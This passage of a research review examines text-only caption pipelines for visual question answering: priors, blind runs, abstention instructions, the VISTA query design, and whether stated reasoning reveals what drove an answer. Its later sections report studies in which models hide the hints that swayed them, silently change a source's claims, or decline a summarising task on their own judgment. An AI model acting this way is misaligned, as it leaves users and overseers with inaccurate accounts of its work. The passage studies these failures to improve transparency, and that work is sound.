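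They also built three simple scorers that choose an option by comparing it with the program's output. These scored 80% to 82% on the original questions, slightly more than the language model, but all three fell to 34.8%, close to chance, on the reworded questions. The language model was therefore doing more than matching exact strings of words, although the original questions did not require it to.

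Replacing the ranges with plain distances in metres, in a second test, removed 83% of the lead for the larger reader and 71% for the smaller one. Most of the lead therefore came from the program sorting each distance into the right range in advance. In an earlier version, the reader had received measurements such as 4.2 metres and still chosen the wrong range. In 54 of the 98 errors on distance questions, the system had perceived the scene correctly. Counting kept its advantage of about 13 points because its options had never shared wording with the text.

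These results also help explain why the readers in OpenEQA gained so little from coordinates. Numbers in a caption are useful only if the reader can calculate with them, and a program can do the calculation first. Anyone can then trace more of the answer by following the program's steps in the log, but more of the decision happens in the captioner instead of the reader.

Sankar and Xu tested this approach on 3,974 new questions that the program was not designed for. The questions used different distance boundaries, 7 and 22 metres, and required comparing types of object or counting objects within a radius. At 7 billion parameters, the text system scored 58.6% and the image model 54.5%. At 3 billion, the text system had no clear lead. Both 7-billion-parameter systems scored about 20 points lower than on the original questions, so the new ones were probably harder with either text or images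 as input.

Format matters even when the object data is perfect. On the development questions, with annotated positions in place of the detectors' output, the reader scored 95.5% with the program's text, 85.7% with an older format and 80.4% with a prose caption. Sankar and Xu treat these figures as exploratory. All three texts described the same annotated objects, so errors in perception cannot explain the 15-point gap between the program's text and the prose. The prose may have left out facts or made them harder for the reader to use.

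### Small readers and missing objects

On the final test questions, they also varied the size of the reader. These are the accuracies in per cent with the detectors' data and with perfect data:

| Parameters in the reader | Detectors' data | Perfect data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 51.4 | 61.5 |
| 1.5 billion | 73.6 | 86.6 |
| 3 billion | 76.7 | 92.5 |
| 7 billion | 78.9 | 97.0 |

With 1.5 billion parameters, the text system beat Moondream, an image model of similar size, by 12.4 points, but with 0.5 billion it lost by 9.7 points. The smallest version did poorly even with perfect data, although the larger versions' results show that the text contained what most questions required. In more than a third of cases, the smallest version's log contains an accurate description followed by a wrong answer.

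For larger reader models, the main problem is what the detectors miss. In one published example, the question is how far away the nearest railing is. The correct answer is "over 15 meters away", but the program's text mentions no railing. In another, the question is how many trash cans are visible. There is one, but the text lists none. The reader may guess from its prior, or it may reason that an undetected object is probably far away.

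In 310 cases the reader answered correctly although a fixed rule applied to the detectors' data gave a wrong answer. Much of this difference can be explained by the answer options, which the rule ignored, rather than by the reader's general knowledge correcting the detectors. When the rule chose the wrong object, that object was usually not among the three options, so the reader could rule it out. The program's text also names a second candidate for such cases. Only a blind run on the same questions could show how many of the 310 answers the reader would have given anyway.

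### Why household questions favour the prior

The correction for chance introduced earlier gives the campus reader a blind retention of (0.409 − 0.333) / (0.789 − 0.333), or about 0.17. OpenEQA's free-text answers have no fixed chance level, so only the uncorrected ratios can be compared. The reader's blind score on the campus questions was 52% of its score with text, while GPT-4's blind score on OpenEQA was 77% of its score with captions.

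The most likely reason is that general knowledge helps a lot in guessing the colour of railings or the contents of a kitchen, but little in judging whether the nearest bollard is 4 or 16 metres away in a particular frame. Other differences also widen the gap. Sankar and Xu screened their questions for cues such as the length and position of the correct option, and their program wrote text to suit the questions, whereas OpenEQA's captioner did not tailor its descriptions of frames in this way. The two studies also used different readers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of household subjects.

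Questions about homes can be made just as hard to guess. *Grounded, or a Good Guesser?* (Shelton, Wingerd and colleagues, 2025) pairs every question with two environments that have different correct answers. A blind reader receives the same input both times, so its probabilities of giving the two correct answers add up to at most 1, and its expected accuracy on the pair is at most 50%. For example, if one home has a brown railing and the other a white one, always answering "brown" is right for only one home.

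The same limit applies to a reader that has captions but ignores them. The prior may still decide the answer, but the design stops it from raising the score above chance. The design also suits a text-only pipeline because an experimenter can compare the two captions. When the reader answers "brown" for both homes, it has overridden its caption if the second caption mentions a white railing, but the captioner is at fault if neither caption mentions the colour.

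## Attempts to tie the reader to the caption, and whether it says when it departs from it

Paired questions can expose a reader that answers "brown" regardless of what its caption says about the railing, but they don't change the reader. Developers have tried to tie readers to their captions by instructing them to use nothing else, by letting them decline to answer, and by making them request each fact separately. None of these methods removes the reader's prior, so it also matters whether the reader's written reasons mention the prior when the prior determined the answer.

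### Instructions to use only the caption

The prompt in *CapRL* requires the reader to answer "strictly based on the caption", even when the answer seems obvious. In one worked example, the caption describes a child waving a British flag, and the question is what colour the flag is. "Red, white, and blue" is among the options, but the prompt gives "cannot answer" as the correct response. The prompt in *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) also forbids the reader to use clues in the question.

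These prompts are meant to measure how much a caption contains, so they exclude as much outside knowledge as they can. A working pipeline could hardly use such a strict rule, because it includes a language model for its general knowledge. A more practical rule would let the reader interpret what the caption mentions but not add details of its own. The reader could then infer the colours of a British flag, which are always the same, but not the colour of a refrigerator, which is only probably silver. These inferences differ in how likely they are to be right, and a written instruction leaves the reader to decide how likely is enough.

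The clearest measurements of such instructions come from question answering over text. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two models short reference texts and questions in three parts, where the text often covered only some of the parts. One question, for example, was about an overseas degree, an English test score and a grade average. The ordinary prompt introduced the text as reference material. A second version added an instruction to answer only from that material and to point out any part it did not cover. A judge model then looked for claims without support in the text. The table gives the results in per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, followed in brackets by those with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5:

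| Model | Prompt | Uncovered parts answered anyway | Covered parts with an unsupported addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary | 71 (85) | 25 (56) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | With instruction | 0 (2) | 2 (17) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 90 (93) | 26 (41) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With instruction | 6 (9) | 8 (19) |

The instruction almost entirely stopped both models from filling gaps. It didn't make Claude Haiku 4.5 withhold any answers that the text supported, while Llama 3.1 8B withheld 7% of them. This is a pilot with 30 cases, and the same person wrote all the cases and checked the judges' decisions by hand.

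The departures from the text that remained after the instruction were mostly exaggerations. Where the text had "many job sites prohibit bots", a model answered with a flat "no". A reader could do the same with a caption, turning "most of the parked cars are white" into "the cars are white". Someone comparing the two could easily miss the change because the answer's words all appear in the caption. In Mohammadi's last hand check, he and the judges agreed on only 20 and 22 of 30 parts, and most of the disagreements were about additions to covered answers.

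The instruction works less well when the text contradicts something the model has learned. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) had models summarise 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair differed only in their central claim, which agreed with the model's knowledge in one and conflicted with it in the other. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a separate disclaimer. Every model was less faithful to the conflicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. An explicit instruction to be faithful raised the overall score by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models, but lowered it for five of them.

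One of those five, Gemma-3 12B, had often reported a claim accurately and then added that it was false. The instruction not to add any opinion or judgment also ruled out these disclaimers, and the model's faithfulness on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. Developers of caption pipelines could make the same mistake by allowing the reader only to repeat the caption. The reader would then have no permitted way to flag an implausible detail, so any departure from the caption would come without any indication.

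Like the rates for ClashEval's altered passages, these rates don't carry over directly to captions. Zahraei and colleagues found almost no gap between the two kinds of document on subjects where the models had no firm belief. Ordinary captions probably fall between those subjects and ones where the models did have a firm belief.

More forceful wording adds little. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) tested instructions of three strengths and measured whether models' conclusions followed an intermediate text after it was altered. On a fact-checking dataset, Falcon-3 7B's score rose from 0.46 to 0.62 with stronger wording. Gemma-2 2B's score rose from 0.14 to 0.33 with the detailed instruction but fell to 0.13 with the most detailed one. For most models, the two strongest instructions gave nearly the same result.

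### Letting the reader decline

An instruction to use only the caption works best if the reader also has an acceptable response for when the caption lacks the fact. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the reader nearly always declined when it had no caption, but a missing caption is the easiest case to recognise. Stronger reasoning does not seem to solve the harder cases. *EARS* (2026) cites AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of several kinds of unanswerable question, as evidence that even strong reasoning models often answer when they should abstain.

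Related but inapplicable text is one of the harder cases. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open-weight models true statements about the wrong subject, such as a state's minimum wage in 2016 when the question was about 2015. The equivalent in a caption would be the colour of a woman's jacket when the question is about the man beside her. They counted only questions that a model had answered correctly with no text, and compared an ordinary prompt with an instruction to use only applicable text and otherwise abstain. These are the average results in per cent:

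| Response to the inapplicable statement | Ordinary prompt | With instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 56.8 | 7.0 |
| Wrong answer suggested by the statement | 29.3 | 15.1 |
| Abstained | 12.2 | 77.9 |

Abstentions rose by about 66 points. Roughly 50 of those points replaced correct answers, and 14 replaced the suggested error. This is a bad result if accuracy is the goal, but most of the loss is intended if the text is supposed to explain the answers. The statement did not support the correct answers, so the models must have supplied them from their priors.

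Other results count against the instruction even by that standard. When the text contained the right answer, the instruction lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 91.3%. When the text contained a false statement that applied to the question, the instruction required the models to use it, but they repeated it slightly less often, 69.4% of the time instead of 75.4%. The instruction therefore made the models more cautious in general without tying them more closely to the text.

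When a system passes on many captions, the captions may also disagree. Given a true statement and a false one together, models with the instruction abstained in only 44.5% of cases, although it required them to. Under the ordinary prompt, the order of the statements had a large effect. Models chose the false answer 3.9% of the time when the true statement came first and 38.1% of the time when the false statement came first.

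Permission to abstain also doesn't protect against a captioner's errors. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested three small frozen models that were allowed to abstain. They answered at most 3% of questions when the retrieved passages lacked the answer. When one passage gave a plausible wrong name in place of the right one, they answered 41.6%, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Setiawan counts all such answers as failures because he wants models to detect bad evidence. For someone who wants the log to explain the answer, a repeated error is in one sense a success, because the reader followed its text and a person with the photograph can find the mistake in the caption.

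He also tried comparing the model's answer to each question with a blind answer, given without the passages. If the blind answer was confident and differed from the answer with the passages, the system abstained. This lowered the answer rate on misleading passages to 13.3% but discarded many correct answers. With captions, the check would discard answers just when the caption corrected a wrong expectation. If the reader expected a silver refrigerator and the caption said it was red, the system would abstain, but a caption that confirmed the expectation would pass. It would be better to log the blind answer and keep the reader's answer.

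### How VISTA makes the reader ask

Ye and colleagues' VISTA system restricts what the reader receives instead of instructing it to ignore its prior knowledge. The reader, a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, gets the question and the answer options. At each turn it writes a thought and then either one query or a final answer. Its prompt assigns it the role of a visually impaired person questioning an interpreter, with instructions not to reveal or paraphrase the original question.

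Each query goes to a frozen vision-language model, the *sensor*, which receives only the image and that query. The sensor may report whether something is present, its basic properties, its position, simple activities, printed text and counts, and may give one short overview of the scene. It should refuse anything that calls for inference, outside knowledge or an opinion. One example in the paper asks whether some men are assembling parts of a building. An end-to-end model answers yes because of scaffolding and work clothes. VISTA's reader asks the sensor what the men are doing and correctly answers no.

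Most of the tests used SpuriVerse, which consists of about 1,200 questions with misleading visual cues, along with MMVP, which targets visual differences that models tend to miss, and a selection from SeedBench, which covers everyday scenes. This table gives the accuracies in per cent when Qwen2.5-VL-7B is both the end-to-end model and VISTA's sensor:

| System | SpuriVerse | MMVP | SeedBench |
|---|---|---|---|
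| End-to-end model, direct answer | 37.5 | 51.3 | 75.3 |
| End-to-end model, step by step | 47.4 | 52.7 | 77.6 |
| End-to-end model after reinforcement learning | 44.5 | 53.3 | 78.0 |
| VISTA, untrained reader | 46.3 | 46.7 | 68.9 |
| VISTA, trained reader | 53.8 | 50.0 | 76.4 |

The fully frozen version of VISTA scores 8.8 points higher on SpuriVerse than direct answers. But its reader writes out its reasoning, so the fairer comparison is with the end-to-end model that also does so, and that model scores higher on all three tests. Its lead on SpuriVerse is small enough to be due to chance, but passing everything through short replies lowers VISTA's score by 6.0 points on MMVP and 8.7 on SeedBench. VISTA clearly leads on SpuriVerse only after its reader is trained with reinforcement learning, when it is no longer a pipeline of frozen models.

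The frozen version did better with another sensor, Llama-3.2-Vision. It scored 44.4% on SpuriVerse, compared with 38.9% for the end-to-end model reasoning step by step. On MMVP, however, it scored 10 points below that model's direct answers. SpuriVerse may also favour a differently designed system, because its creators built it from cases where vision-language models had failed.

Refusals explain only part of the result. When Ye and colleagues let the sensor answer every query, accuracy on SpuriVerse fell by 3.1 points with the untrained reader and 2.4 points with the trained one, while accuracy on SeedBench rose slightly. Training the reader raised SpuriVerse accuracy by 7.5 points.

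The scores also partly reflect a prior unrelated to the images. In the original SpuriVerse, more than 60% of the correct answers are option B, so Ye and colleagues shuffled the options for their main results. The trained reader with the Llama sensor scored 55.1% before shuffling and 46.5% after, which suggests that a preference for B accounted for much of the difference. They report no blind run on the three tests.

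### What the exchanges reveal

People judged 30 of the trained reader's traces (the written records of its thoughts, queries and replies) on SpuriVerse. They found that 77% did not rely on the misleading cue, compared with 43% for the end-to-end model's step-by-step reasoning. This supports the design, but the judges could find a cue only if the text mentioned it. VISTA's sensor was the same vision-language model as the end-to-end baseline, so a cue in the image could still mislead it. For example, if scaffolding led the sensor to report that a man was building something, the trace would contain that short factual reply but no mention of scaffolding.

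The reader and sensor are also less separate than the rules suggest. In one published exchange, the reader must determine whether a person is stretching one arm or both above their head. Its second query repeats that question almost word for word, the sensor replies "Both arms", and the reader gives that as its answer. The sensor had in effect answered the whole question, and its answer was wrong. Ye and colleagues also compared 100 of the sensor's decisions with human labels. People would have refused about 14% of the queries the sensor answered, because those queries called for inference.

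Because the exchange is in writing, the human judges could also look for the source of the errors in a second group of 100 traces, all ending in wrong answers. They attributed 56% of the errors to the sensor, 28% to the reader and 13% to other causes. The reader's errors included guessing without enough information and choosing the wrong letter. Ye and colleagues attribute the missing 3% to rounding, which cannot be right for a sample of exactly 100, but this hardly affects the conclusion that the sensor caused most of the failures.

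The trained reader sometimes recovered from such failures. In the published example, the image shows two sculptures and the question is how many people there are. The sensor first reports two sculptures, then answers "Two" to a query about people. The reader rephrases its queries, and the sensor answers "No" to whether any people are present but "Two" again to how many there are. The reader then correctly answers zero.

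The reader treated the sensor's count as a mistake largely because it had already assumed that the picture contained no people. It wrote this after the first reply, which mentioned two sculptures but did not rule out a visitor standing beside them. The sensor's single "No" supported the assumption, but relying on such an assumption would make the reader reject a correct count in another picture. Unlike a plain caption and answer, though, the log shows that the reader overrode a reply and the reason it gave for doing so.

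When the reader asks for facts one at a time, its prior also guides which questions it asks. Suppose a robot's reader has to decide whether a trolley will fit through a doorway. It may ask how wide the door is and whether it is open, but not whether a cat is asleep behind the trolley, because nothing in the question or in its expectations suggests a cat. The decision could then be bad even if every reply in the log is true. The sensor's overview helps only if it mentions the cat, and it may not, because an overview covers the dominant objects. In VISTA's tests, the answer options also gave the reader hints about what to ask, which a free-form question would not.

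Asking more questions reduces the problem but does not remove its source. After training, the reader's conversations on SpuriVerse grew from an average of 3.4 rounds to 7.3, but the reader still chose every question. A fixed checklist would not depend on the reader's expectations, but the captioners that Yang and colleagues tested wrote less useful descriptions when given one.

### Whether the stated reasons mention the prior

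Zeng and colleagues made an event log from first-person video and had GPT-3 answer a question from it. GPT-3 explained its answer with "I saw on the porch a package". The sentence continues the log's diary style and may be accurate about the person who wore the camera. But it is false as an account of how GPT-3 reached the answer, because GPT-3 had received only text and could at best have drawn on a log entry.

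An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but reasoning models write their explanation first, so it can affect the answer. To test whether the explanation also mentions what actually influenced the answer, researchers add a hint that points to a particular option. They then take the cases where the model chooses that option and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (2026), the first such experiments, by Turpin and colleagues, used patterns like the position of the correct answers in worked examples. These patterns swayed the models' answers, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1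 about 39%. *Lie to Me* describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were still substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, though it used only one type of hint.

The answer users see can leave out information that appears in the model's reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 12 open-weight reasoning models, 498 exam questions and six types of misleading hint. It examines 10,506 cases in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning and the visible answer differed in what they disclosed about the hint. The rate ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash, and was 23.7% for DeepSeek-R1, the reader in *Be My Eyes*. Some models may have made the same mistake without the hint, so the hint may not have influenced every case.

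Zahraei and colleagues' experiment is closer to the case of a reader overriding its caption, because the model's own belief influences what it reports. When asked to reason before summarising a document, GPT-4o most commonly failed by changing the document's claim after reasoning only about structure or style, without mentioning whether the claim was true. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually discussed the claim, but argued that the document was misinformation and declined to report it as written. It gave its reasons but did not carry out the task. DeepSeek-V3 reasoned neutrally and reported the claim unchanged in 81.3% of cases.

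Step-by-step reasoning did not make the models more faithful to the source. For Llama-3.1-70B, the gap between documents that agreed with the model's prior and those that conflicted with it grew from 26.1 to 40.7 points. A developer who adds such reasoning to make a pipeline more transparent may therefore also make the model rely more on its prior, as happened with the unusual pictures that Ma and colleagues tested.

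The rates from these experiments don't transfer directly to captions. Several of the hints are improper, such as leaked answers, so training may have discouraged models from mentioning them. Relying on common sense is not improper, so there is little reason for a reader to leave out "refrigerators are usually silver". But a prior may be harder to report than a hint, because a hint is a particular piece of text in the prompt, while a prior affects which words are likely throughout the answer. The reader may produce "the silver refrigerator" without a separate step of assuming the colour.

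Blind runs, in which the reader answers without the caption, allow a direct test of whether it says when it departs from the caption. An experimenter would collect questions for which the caption omits the needed fact and the reader gives the same answer with and without the caption. The fact must then have come from somewhere else, and the experimenter could count how often the reader says so in its written reasoning, for instance by noting that the caption gives no colour.

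### What written reasoning is still good for

A reader's reasoning can reveal some cases where it relied on its prior, but the lack of a mention does little to rule this out. Suppose the prior decides half of a reader's answers, and the reader mentions this in 39% of those cases and never otherwise. A mention then makes it certain that the prior decided the answer. Without a mention, the probability that the prior decided it falls only from 50% to 38%, since 0.305 / (0.305 + 0.5) ≈ 0.38.

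People can also check the reasoning against the caption, and longer reasoning gives them more chances than a one-word answer to find a fact that didn't come from the caption. VISTA's queries are an even better record, because they are actions as well as statements. The sensor responded to the queries the reader actually sent, so the list of queries reliably shows which facts the reader requested and which it didn't.

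On some tasks, the written reasoning of vision-language models also influences their answers, since accuracy changed sharply when other researchers replaced or altered that reasoning. The same test works on a caption reader. If someone changes "the caption gives no colour, so probably silver" to "so probably red" and the answer changes too, that sentence helped produce the answer.
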